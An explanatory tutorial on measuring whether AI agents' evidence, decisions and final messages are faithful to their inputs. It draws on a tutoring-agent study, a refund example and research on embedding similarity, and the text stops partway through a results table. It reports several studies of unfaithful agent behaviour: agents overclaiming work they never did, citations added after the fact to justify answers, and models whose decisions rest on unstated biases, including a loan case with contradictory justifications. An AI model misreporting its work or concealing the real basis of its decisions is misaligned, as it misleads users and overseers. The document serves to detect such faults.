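# How to check whether an AI agent's evidence, decisions and messages are faithful to its inputs

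## What an agent's evidence, decision and message can be faithful to

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database query, a file reader or a web browser, so it can carry out a task over several steps with little supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, review code and screen applications. Many agents work in stages: they read some material, write down what is relevant, pick an action and then tell a person what they decided or did. That person often sees only the final text. Checking an agent for faithfulness means checking whether each stage follows from the one before it. But researchers use the word "faithful" for at least two relations, and a test for one can miss a failure of the other.

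### Four stages and three links

The raw inputs are whatever the agent received or observed, such as logs, documents, screens and tool results. The evidence is the agent's written extract or summary of those inputs. The decision is the action or policy the agent selects, and the message is the final text it gives its user. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain for Copa, a tutoring agent for high school science.

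A link is the relation between two successive stages:

- Inputs to evidence. Grounding is how far the evidence reflects the raw inputs.
- Evidence to decision. Decision alignment is how well the decision fits the evidence. (This has nothing to do with "AI alignment", which concerns an AI system's values.)
- Decision to message. Message faithfulness is how well the message matches the decision and what the agent did.

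Checking claims about what the agent did requires one more record, the execution log of tool calls and their results, which is kept by the software around the agent, often called a scaffold. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of coding agents on the fact that the agent writes its plan and closing report, while the scaffold records the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the transcript of a run in the same way. It counts a final response as an overclaim when the response reports work that the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This criterion requires no guess about intent and applies regardless of the quality of the delivered work.

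The system keeps the raw inputs and the log, and the agent writes the rest. Checking grounding, or checking a message against the log, compares the agent's text with a record the agent didn't write. Decision alignment has no such outside record, because the same model writes both the evidence and the decision, so agreement between them may show only that the model is consistent with itself. In practice, the raw inputs can also include the agent's own text, such as a note it saved earlier and later read back.

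### A refund case

Suppose a shop lets customers return goods within 30 days of delivery, and an agent handles the requests. One order arrived on 9 March. On 12 April, 34 days later, the customer asked to return it.

| Record | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Delivery 9 March; return request 12 April; limit 30 days | The shop's systems |
| Evidence | "34 days" | The agent |
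| Decision | Refuse the refund | The agent |
| Message | The request came 34 days after delivery, past the limit, so there is no refund | The agent |
| Execution log | Order lookup, policy lookup, no payment issued | The software around the agent |

### Correctness, support, dependence and plausibility

A statement is correct if it is true. A decision is correct if it is right given the facts and the rules in force. Correctness depends on the world, so an agent can be perfectly faithful to its inputs and still be wrong. Suppose the courier entered the wrong date and the parcel arrived on 20 March. Then only 23 days have passed, and the refusal is wrong even though the agent made no mistake in handling its inputs.

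An earlier text supports a later one if it gives sufficient reason to accept the later one. Research on automatic summaries separates support from correctness. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the source article did not support. One article about the London mayoral election never gave the year. A model wrote "2016" in its summary, which was true but not supported by the article. Over 90% of the additions from outside the articles were false. The models in that study are old, and little can be inferred about current models from their error rates, but the distinction between support and correctness does not depend on those rates.

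Entailment is the technical concept closest to "support". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* uses the standard definition: one text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. A stricter version requires the inference to be justified. This version is better for checking agents, because people sometimes draw inferences they should not. Entailment has a direction. "The request came 34 days after delivery" entails "the request came more than 30 days after delivery", but not the reverse.

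The evidence "34 days" supports a refusal only together with the 30-day limit, so whoever checks that link must also see the rule. Support can also weaken over a chain of stages, since "most likely true" leaves room for error at every step. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

Dependence is a causal relation, meaning that changing the earlier stage would change the later one. Reading the texts cannot establish whether it holds. For example, in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19, which a model first reduces to 18 − 19 and then solves. The numbers wrap around at 97, so the answer is 96 instead of −1. A model can compute that answer from the middle step,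 which they call stepwise reasoning, or directly from the original expression while ignoring the middle step, which they call skip-step reasoning. The printed chain is the same either way. But if the 18 in the middle step is changed to 50, a stepwise model answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

Wang and colleagues therefore use two definitions of faithful reasoning. The weaker one requires the chain to be consistent, and the stronger one requires the answer to respond to such an edit. In less artificial settings, too, an answer can be consistent with the reasoning without depending on it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edits the checklists and rubrics that a model fills in before it decides, because a decision that agrees with them may not have relied on them.

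Plausibility is how convincing a text is to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Researchers still cite this version of the contrast, though the paper draws on earlier work and traces the term "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the worrying example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong.

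Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. Testing whether users perform better with the explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning.

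This advice is sound for dependence but does not apply to support, because a careful person can judge support by comparing the two texts.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In work on summaries, a text is "faithful" if its source supports it, while in work on model reasoning, stated reasons are faithful if the answer depended on them, meaning that they are the reasons that produced it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both senses and then adopts the one about reasoning.

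Researchers who study citations use "faithfulness" in different senses. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study systems that retrieve documents and then cite them in an answer. They use "citation correctness" to mean that the cited document supports the statement, and they note that other researchers call this "answer faithfulness". They call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" because it learned the answer in training, then cite any retrieved document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks identical to one from a model that used the document.

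An earlier study found post-rationalization, in which a model cites a source it did not use to produce its answer, in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with a control they considered necessary and found it in roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions. The first figure is a maximum and the second comes from a modified method, so they do not show a trend over time. Either rate is high enough to matter to someone who treats a citation as proof of where an answer came from.

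*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) requires both relations. It counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position and an inserted counter-argument changes the reasoning or the answer. Accuracy is not part of the definition. Across twelve models, the relation between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and statistically insignificant after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, so a team cannot infer one from the other.

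How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, and notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models. When a vendor or a paper reports a "faithfulness" score, the score's meaning depends on the procedure used to produce it. Comparing two texts can measure at most how well one supports the other, while testing whether an output depends on an input requires changing something and observing the result.

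### Four ways for the refund agent to fail

Each variant below changes the refund case in one place. The raw inputs still show 34 days and a 30-day limit.

| Variant | Evidence | Decision | Message | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted days | "24 days" | Approve | A refund is coming | Grounding: the inputs do not support the evidence |
| Unsupported approval | "34 days" | Approve | A refund is coming | Decision alignment: the evidence and the limit do not support the decision |
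| False promise | "34 days" | Refuse | A refund is coming | Message faithfulness: the message contradicts the decision |
| Hidden flag | "34 days" | Refuse | No refund, because 34 days have passed | Dependence: the decision did not rest on the evidence |

In the case with the miscounted days, the decision and message both follow correctly from the evidence. Twenty-four days is within the limit, so the rule requires approval, and the message reports the approval accurately. A reviewer who starts from the evidence will pass the case, and can find the error only by going back to the two dates. In the case with the unsupported approval, anyone who compares the evidence with the rule can see the error. It can still go unnoticed for a long time, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

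The promise can be shown to be false without relying on the agent's own texts, because the log contains no payment. The message seems plausible to the customer until the money fails to arrive.

The hidden flag is harder to detect. Suppose the customer's account record, which the agent loaded along with the order, has a flag for frequent returns. The shop's policy gives that flag no role in refunds, so the agent was entitled to leave it out of the evidence. But the flag caused the refusal, and the agent would have refused at 24 days as well. Reading the texts won't reveal this fault, because the evidence is true, the refusal is right under the policy, each text supports the next, and the explanation is convincing. The fault does harm when another customer with the same flag asks for a refund on day 12 and is wrongly refused.

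Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found what they call "unverbalized biases" in models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if adding or removing it shifts a model's decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount, and the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

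Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, those that mentioned a minority religion had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The size of the shift also shows that dependence is a matter of degree. Religion did not change most of these decisions, whereas the invented flag alone determines the outcome of the refund case.

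### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the null hypothesis

Automatic checks often begin by scoring how similar two texts are, which takes less computation than judging whether one supports the other. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted a model called BERT to produce sentence embeddings that can be compared directly. This cut the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds.

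Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two such vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. Cosine similarity is useful for finding texts on the same subject, but it cannot measure entailment, because the score is the same whichever text comes first, while one text can entail another without the reverse being true.

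A score also needs something to be compared with, because two texts from the same shop will share vocabulary whatever the agent did. Statisticians use a null hypothesis for this, a statement that the effect under study is absent. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), guidance from the American Statistical Association, gives as typical cases that there is no difference between two groups or no relationship between a factor and an outcome. For the refund agent, a null hypothesis about grounding would be that the evidence it writes for an order is no more closely related to that order's records than to any other order's records.

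## A first measurement with word overlap, embedding similarity and shuffled pairs

The study of Copa, a tutoring agent for high school science, tested a null hypothesis of this kind at each of the three links. Its method needs only a small embedding model and the texts an agent has already written, so almost any team whose agent works in stages could use it. The scores are a useful first measurement, but they establish less than a reader might expect from the names of the links.

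### Copa and its four sub-agents

Copa is an agent that works with pairs of students in C2STEM, a program in which they assemble blocks of code to simulate motion, such as a truck stopping at a sign. It follows a framework called Evidence-Decision-Feedback, in which it gathers evidence about the students' progress, decides what kind of help they need, and writes feedback that carries out that decision. According to *Clayton Cohn* (2026), Vanderbilt University's profile of the lead researcher, this means that "every response can be traced back to a specific, understandable reason".

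Four sub-agents, all GPT-5 models with different instructions, share the work:

- The StrategyAgent reads the sequence of student actions and labels their approach, for example TINKERING for systematic trial and error.
- The AssessmentAgent combines that label with the current code and earlier assessments, and labels how the students are doing, for example STRUGGLING.
- The KnowledgeAgent compares the code with an expert's version and retrieves the physics or programming material the students seem to lack.
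- The DialogueAgent talks to the students. When they send a message, it labels the state of the conversation, chooses a policy and writes the reply. One policy is PROBE_UNDERSTANDING, which means asking a question before offering a fix.

The first three run in the background while the students work, and they update a shared record called the learner model. Students expect a quick answer, so a single sub-agent handles both the decision and the feedback. Each sub-agent also writes a short justification for its output. The researchers call all these justifications "evidence", including the DialogueAgent's, and this affects what the second link measures.

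*A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2026) includes one complete chain. The students were programming a drone to drop a package on a target. Their code set the package's starting vertical velocity to gravity instead of zero, and the package flew upward.

| Stage | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Students and C2STEM | "why is our package flying?"; the faulty code block; recent actions |
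| Evidence | StrategyAgent | TINKERING |
| Evidence | AssessmentAgent | STRUGGLING; "PACKAGE sets y_velocity to gravity instead of 0" |
| Evidence | KnowledgeAgent | Start the vertical velocity at 0 and use gravity as the acceleration |
| Dialogue state | DialogueAgent | INFORMATION_SEEKING; "The student is confused about why their package is flying upward." |
| Decision | DialogueAgent | PROBE_UNDERSTANDING; "probe their understanding of how velocity and acceleration relate before suggesting any fix" |
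| Message | DialogueAgent | A question about what connects an object's change of speed to the force on it |

The students answered "is it velocity? or acceleration?", which the researchers took as confirmation that Copa had diagnosed the confusion correctly.

The classroom study ran for six weeks, with one two-hour session a week, and the analysis covers three tasks. C2STEM logged 7,017 student actions, and the students and Copa exchanged 238 conversation turns. The first version of the paper gives the sample as 33 pairs of students. The revised version, which renames the agent CoSMoAgent, explains that 11 pairs each worked on three tasks, making 33 pair-sessions. The researchers report an average of about 213 actions per pair per session, which fits the revised account because 7,017 divided by 33 is about 213.

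### The procedure for each link

For grounding, the researchers used keyword recall, the share of content words in the log that reappear in the evidence. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Split the log text and the evidence into tokens, which are roughly words.
2. Reduce each token to its stem with the Porter stemmer, a set of rules that strips word endings. "Accelerates" and "acceleration" both become "acceler".
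3. Keep only tokens that are longer than three characters and contain at least one letter.
4. Count the log tokens that also occur in the evidence, and divide by the number of log tokens.
5. Average over all cases. Then pair each log with evidence from a randomly chosen case, average again, and repeat this 100 times to get the shuffled baseline.

If L is the set of tokens left from the log and E the set left from the evidence, step 4 is:

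keyword recall = |L ∩ E| / |L|

For the other two links, the researchers encoded both texts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a Sentence-BERT model they chose for its balance between size and performance, and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors. With n pairs of vectors a and b, the two averages are:

actual score = (1/n) Σ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

shuffled score = (1/n) Σ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

Here π is a random reordering of the cases, so b_π(i) usually comes from a different case than aᵢ. The researchers drew 1,000 reorderings for each of these links.

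| Link | Texts compared | Measure | Actual | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Student log and extracted evidence | Keyword recall | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Decision alignment | Dialogue state summary and dialogue policy | Cosine similarity | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Message faithfulness | Dialogue policy and reply | Cosine similarity | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The researchers describe the actual scores as roughly double the baselines, which is accurate for the first and third links, but the ratio for the second is about 1.6. They report p < 0.001 for all three, although 100 reorderings are too few to establish a p-value that small for grounding.

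A grounding score of 0.43 means that, on average, 43% of the log's content words appeared in the evidence written for it. Evidence from a random case still contained 21% of them, because all the pairs of students worked on similar problems and used the same vocabulary of positions, velocities and drones. So Copa's evidence was related to the particular log it came from. If the shuffling mixed the three tasks, though, part of the gap may only show that the evidence matched the task, for example by mentioning trucks when the problem was about a truck.

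### What keyword recall cannot detect

Before the sub-agents read the log, software translates each raw action into plain words. The researchers' example is "Set Velocity to 4 m/s". Applying the token filter to that entry gives:

| Token | Characters | Contains a letter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 3 | Yes | No |
| Velocity | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| to | 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | No | No |
| m/s | 3 | Yes | No |

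Only "velocity" passes the filter, so evidence that reads "the students set the velocity to 4 m/s" and evidence that reads "the students set the velocity to 40 m/s" both have a recall of 1 out of 1. In the truck task, those speeds are about 14 and 144 kilometers per hour. The filter removes every number written in digits, however long, because digits are not letters. It also removes "not" and "no" because they are too short. For an agent that handles refunds, doses or invoices, the filter discards the details most likely to do harm if they are wrong.

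Word order doesn't affect the score either. The AssessmentAgent found that the package "sets y_velocity to gravity instead of 0". Swapping "gravity" and "0" gives "sets y_velocity to 0 instead of gravity", which describes the correct program. The two sentences contain the same words, so they get the same recall against any log, even though only the first would lead a tutor to look for a bug in the vertical velocity.

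Recall also doesn't fall when the agent invents something. Its denominator counts only words from the log, so adding "the students copied this code from another pair" to evidence that already covers the log doesn't lower the score. A team could also compute the share of evidence words that occur in the log, which would penalize some inventions. But it would also penalize the KnowledgeAgent for doing its job of retrieving physics that the students' code lacks.

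Condensing the input, on the other hand, sharply lowers keyword recall. In the refund case, the raw inputs were "Delivery 9 March; return request 12 April; limit 30 days". The filter keeps seven tokens: delivery, March, return, request, April, limit and days. The agent's evidence, "34 days", is correct and is what the decision needs, but it contains only one of the seven, for a recall of 0.14. An agent that copied the whole record and added "so 24 days have passed" would score 7 out of 7 with the wrong answer. Subtracting the shuffled baseline does not remove this advantage, because a copied record matches its own case perfectly and other cases only in their shared vocabulary. Tuning an agent to raise its keyword recall will therefore push it toward copying.

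The score also depends on how the software prepares the text. The method description does not specify whether the length filter runs before or after stemming. "Days" has four characters and passes, but its stem has three and does not, so the correct refund evidence scores 0 if the filter runs after stemming. The way text is split into tokens matters even more for code. The faulty block in the drone example reads "[set velocity to x: (x_velocity of Drone) y: (gravity)]". If the software keeps names with underscores whole, four tokens pass the filter and the AssessmentAgent's finding contains only one of them, "gravity", for a recall of 0.25. If it splits names at the underscore, the finding contains two of three distinct tokens, for a recall of 0.67. Scores from two projects are comparable only if both prepared their texts in the same way, and a value like 0.43 means little without its own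 baseline.

Keyword recall also has no obvious target value. More than half of the log's content words did not reappear in Copa's evidence. The sub-agents may have dropped irrelevant detail, or they may have missed something important. Keyword recall can't distinguish the two because it gives every surviving word the same weight.

### What the second and third scores compare

The second link is supposed to run from evidence to decision, and in Copa's design the evidence comes from the three background sub-agents. Cohn and colleagues describe scoring this link by encoding the dialogue policy and a summary of the dialogue state, rather than the policy and the sub-agents' findings. The DialogueAgent writes both the policy and the summary while handling the same student message.

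In the drone example, this would mean comparing "The student is confused about why their package is flying upward" with the instruction to probe how velocity and acceleration relate. Neither text includes the AssessmentAgent's finding about the faulty code. If the AssessmentAgent had wrongly reported that the drone was flying too fast, and the DialogueAgent had ignored this and written the same two sentences, the score would be identical, because the calculation uses nothing from the background sub-agents.

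The researchers interpret 0.64 as strong coherence between the extracted evidence and the policy. The procedure fits a narrower reading better, that the DialogueAgent's account of the conversation and its reason for the policy tend to be about the same thing. This is useful to check because a mismatch would point to a fault in the DialogueAgent. But a model that writes two consecutive sentences about the same question will usually stay on topic, whether or not it used the learner model. To score the link described in the framework, a team would have to encode the findings of the three background sub-agents and compare them with the policy. Even that score would not measure whether the findings support the policy or whether the policy depends on them.

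Another result from the study is more informative about whether Copa's decisions track its inputs. C2STEM grades the students' code against a rubric, and the researchers compared this grade with the policies Copa chose. They used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. As students completed more of a task, Copa probed their understanding less often (ρ = −0.34), suggested concrete actions more often (ρ = 0.33), and more often pushed them to go beyond the task (ρ = 0.42). The grade depends on the students' code and not on the DialogueAgent's wording, so these correlations connect Copa's decisions to something outside the agent's own text. But students also asked for direct answers less often as they progressed, and the DialogueAgent could have produced the same shift by reacting to their questions alone.

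The third score compares the policy with the reply. It makes sense for both texts to come from the same sub-agent here, because the score is meant to check whether Copa did what it had decided to do. But similarity is an awkward way to check this for a tutor that withholds answers. In the drone example, the policy names velocity and acceleration, but the reply uses neither word because naming the right quantity would have given away what the students were supposed to work out. A reply that broke the policy by stating the fix could easily have shared more words with it.

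Copa's replies are also an easy case because most are questions or hints, which contain few claims about what the agent has done. The Copa procedure has no step for checking such claims against an execution log, but an agent that promises refunds would need that step.

### What the method is good for

Despite these limits, the method is worth using at the start of an evaluation. It needs no human labels and no second language model as a judge, and it runs on every case instead of a sample. Counting words and encoding short texts takes very little compute, so a team can repeat the whole calculation after each change to a prompt or model.

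This measurement is best at exposing a broken pipeline. Suppose a database error attaches each order's evidence to the next order in the list. Each text would still read well, so a reviewer who saw only the messages might not notice the error for some time. The actual score, however, would drop to about the shuffled baseline, because the real pairs would now be mismatched too. Such a fault is conceivable in Copa, because its background sub-agents update the learner model separately from the conversation. Empty evidence is even easier to spot, because its recall is 0.

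Rare faults are much harder to see in an average. With Copa's grounding scores, if one case in ten had evidence from the wrong log, the expected average would be:

0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.408

A fall from 0.43 to 0.41 would probably look like ordinary variation. It makes more sense to read the individual cases with the lowest scores, although some will be short but good summaries.

Averaging over turns also gives more weight to the students who use the agent most. One pair of students sent Copa 48 messages over the three tasks and another sent 7, so the first pair counts almost seven times as much. About 59% of requests for help came before students had completed 40% of a task. A fault that appeared mainly near the end of a task, or mainly with students who rarely asked for help, would have had little effect on the reported scores.

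### The manual review and the students' ratings

The researchers also checked Copa's inferences by hand against screen recordings and the students' conversations. They concluded that its reasoning chains accurately represented the input data and were easy for people to understand. This review could catch errors that word counts miss, such as a wrong number or a reversed diagnosis. However, they give only the drone exchange as an example and report no error rate. The reviewers had also run the study, and the lead author had taught the classes. If people who hadn't built the system had counted the wrong inferences, that count would have been stronger evidence than any of the three scores.

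Cohn and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say their claims about interpretability rest on lexical and embedding-based analyses and need further validation with the people who would use the explanations. They also note that they analyzed a modest amount of conversation, made no direct comparison with other systems, and have only correlational findings because they did not run a randomized trial. They plan to study whether Copa's recorded reasoning helps teachers and students understand and audit it.

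The students were less positive about Copa than the scores might suggest. In an anonymous survey at the end of the study, they rated the statement "I feel like Copa understood what I was doing" 2.69 out of 5 on average, and a statement that its suggestions were useful 2.77. They rated its questions higher, at 3.81 for being appropriate and 3.88 for making them think about their model. Students had been more positive about an earlier version in a focus group reported in *Personalizing Student-Agent Interactions Using Log-Contextualized Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), where several trusted Copa partly because "it knew what we were doing/did".

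The researchers attribute the low ratings to a conflict between Copa's teaching approach and the students' wish for direct answers. The drone exchange makes this plausible, because Copa had found the faulty line of code but the students saw only a general question about force and had no access to the evidence behind it. In another exchange, a student rejected a similar question with "That's not what I asked it at all!" The ratings therefore measure how Copa came across and don't show whether its evidence was right. The grounding score doesn't show this either, since an agent that misread every number in the log could also have scored 0.43.

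## What embedding similarity detects and what it misses

Copa's second and third scores were cosine similarities between sentence embeddings, which avoid some of the faults of keyword recall. An embedding model can match "the parcel came late" with "delivery took too long" even though they share no content words. Its input also includes the digits and short words, such as "not", that the keyword filter discards, but these have little effect on the resulting vector. Embedding similarity mainly measures whether two texts discuss the same thing in similar language, so it is good at detecting evidence attached to the wrong case but poor at detecting a wrong amount or a reversed decision.

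### How training places texts close together

Most embedding models learn by contrast, from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a common form of the training objective. For each text q, with its partner p⁺ and a set of other texts p⁻, the model minimizes:

loss = −log [ e^s(q, p⁺) / ( e^s(q, p⁺) + Σ e^s(q, p⁻) ) ]

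Here s is the cosine similarity. The loss falls when the partner moves closer to q or the other texts move away. In the basic version, the other texts are the partners of randomly chosen items, so they are usually about something else. Suppose q is "When can I return a parcel?", its partner is "You can return parcels within 30 days", and the other texts describe museums and football. The model can pick out the partner by topic and wording alone, and this comparison doesn't penalize it for placing "within 90 days" in almost the same spot as "within 30 days".

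In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) infers that two answers with the same vocabulary and sentence structure will have similar embeddings whether or not they are true. For example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so similarity to the question gives little reason to prefer one. Marín treats this as a working hypothesis because nobody has proved it for every model trained this way.

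Embedding similarity detects errors more easily when they bring in vocabulary from another subject. For a set of 212 questions, Marín had a non-expert write answers from memory. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, using the terms of that subject. Asked about the database command GROUP BY, the non-expert described splitting a query across machines, in the same kind of sentences that a correct answer would use. Embedding similarity picked the correct answer over the non-expert's 88% of the time in subjects like gene editing and 57% in subjects like databases. Guessing would give 50%. Much of what a business agent writes resembles the database case. In "The request came 34 days after delivery", for example, the error that matters is a wrong number, which would leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

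### Negation, numbers and roles

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) altered a long sentence from US federal regulations stating that additional grant funding "may be available". A harmless rewording, "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Changing the phrase to "may not be available" gave the sentence the opposite meaning, yet it scored higher, at 0.98.

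Embedding similarity can also miss negation in short sentences, where one inserted word has more weight. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them the same score. Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings from 0 to 1. The first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 52% of pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% of pairs rated above 0.8.

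Retraining an embedding model can help it detect negation but make it worse at general retrieval. Truong and colleagues found that a widely used model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 to a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. After they trained the model further to push negated sentences away from the originals, the two scores became 0.39 and 0.85. On a test that requires ranking two documents correctly for two contrasting queries, the model's accuracy rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, which matters if the agent uses the same model to search for documents.

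Embedding similarity is no better at detecting changed numbers. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and gave each two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. An embedding model passed an item if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. The average pass rate across 13 models and 18 number formats was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. MiniLM-L6, the model Copa's researchers used, got 50.6% on whole numbers up to 999. Embedding models built from large language models did somewhat better, and the best result for any model and format was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8. The paper left out dates because they are even harder to compare, so embeddings would probably be no better at distinguishing 9 March from 12 April in a refund agent's output.

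Newer models still have this problem. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times, with questions such as whether "2 meters" is more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models ranked 68% of these comparisons correctly on average, and the best model ranked 75% correctly. These scores are higher than in the ownership test, but the task is easier because the texts contain almost nothing except the measurement. Two models they examined closely placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. They also tried reweighting the dimensions of the vectors, in case the vectors encoded size well but cosine similarity obscured it, but this improved the results by only about three points on their correlation scale of 0 to 100.

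Roles are who did what to whom. "The shop owes the customer" and "the customer owes the shop" share every word and their topic, so the training objective does little to separate their embeddings. The evidence that cosine similarity misses roles is less direct than the evidence for negation. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, note that single dimensions of a vector do not correspond to features such as semantic role or phrase type. In one model, two representations of the same sentences had almost no cosine similarity but did about equally well on a large set of language tasks. Grammatical information was encoded in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine similarity does not pick out. A trained classifier might therefore recover a role from an embedding even when swapping the roles barely changes the cosine similarity.

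### Counting the sentences that have a match

A single score for a whole message can hide one bad sentence. A common refinement scores each sentence separately against the evidence. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, used it on 165 runs of a question-answering system with three agents. The calculation takes four steps:

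1. Split the answer into sentences and the evidence into chunks.
2. For each sentence, compute its similarity to every chunk and keep the highest value.
3. Count the sentence as supported if that value reaches a threshold τ, which Li and colleagues set at 0.65.
4. Divide the number of supported sentences by the total.

With S for the answer's sentences and C for the evidence chunks, this is:

support = (1/|S|) Σ 1[ max cos(s, c) ≥ τ ]

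The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over all chunks c in C. If a message has three sentences whose best matches score 0.81, 0.70 and 0.40, its support is 2/3. The third sentence is the one to read first, and the average score of 0.64 would not identify it.

The method still has all the weaknesses of the similarity score. "We will refund you" can closely match "we will not refund you" and count as supported. The method can also reject a correct sentence that draws on two chunks, such as "the request came 34 days after delivery" when the delivery date is in one chunk and the request date in another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can miss entailment and numerical correctness. They used the score alongside warnings about loops and tool failures, and sent selected runs to a language model for a closer check.

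### Why a threshold does not transfer

The meaning of a similarity of 0.65 depends on the embedding model. In Cao's comparison, most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs of sentences that people considered unrelated. E5 models gave the same pairs scores between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.65 would accept nearly everything with an E5 model.

Li and colleagues had the opposite problem with an encoder based on word frequencies instead of a trained sentence model. Average support was 0.05, 0.20 and 0.00 at the benchmark's three difficulty levels. Failed runs without an answer lowered these averages, but some runs with a clean final answer also scored near zero.

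The best threshold also changes with the task. Kersting and colleagues measured cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). Their best threshold was 0.20 for finding wrong answers about federal regulations, 0.42 for finding new material in pairs of sentences from novels, and 0.494 for deciding whether a whole book was new. The last threshold fell between two books with distances of 0.494 and 0.495, so a tiny change in the data could have moved it.

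A team therefore has to set the threshold using its own labeled cases, and set it again after changing the embedding model, the chunk size or the style of the messages. If few of those cases contain realistic errors, the threshold may look much better than it is.

### Opposite results on the same benchmark

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether embedding similarity can detect false answers. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The main detector averaged three scores: the embedding distance between answer and document, a model's estimate of whether the document entails each sentence of the answer, and a comparison of single words. A higher score meant a more suspicious answer. Sinha set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 95% of answers known to be false, then counted how many faithful answers it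 also flagged.

| Test set | Source of the errors | False answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Outputs of six language models | 95% | 88% |

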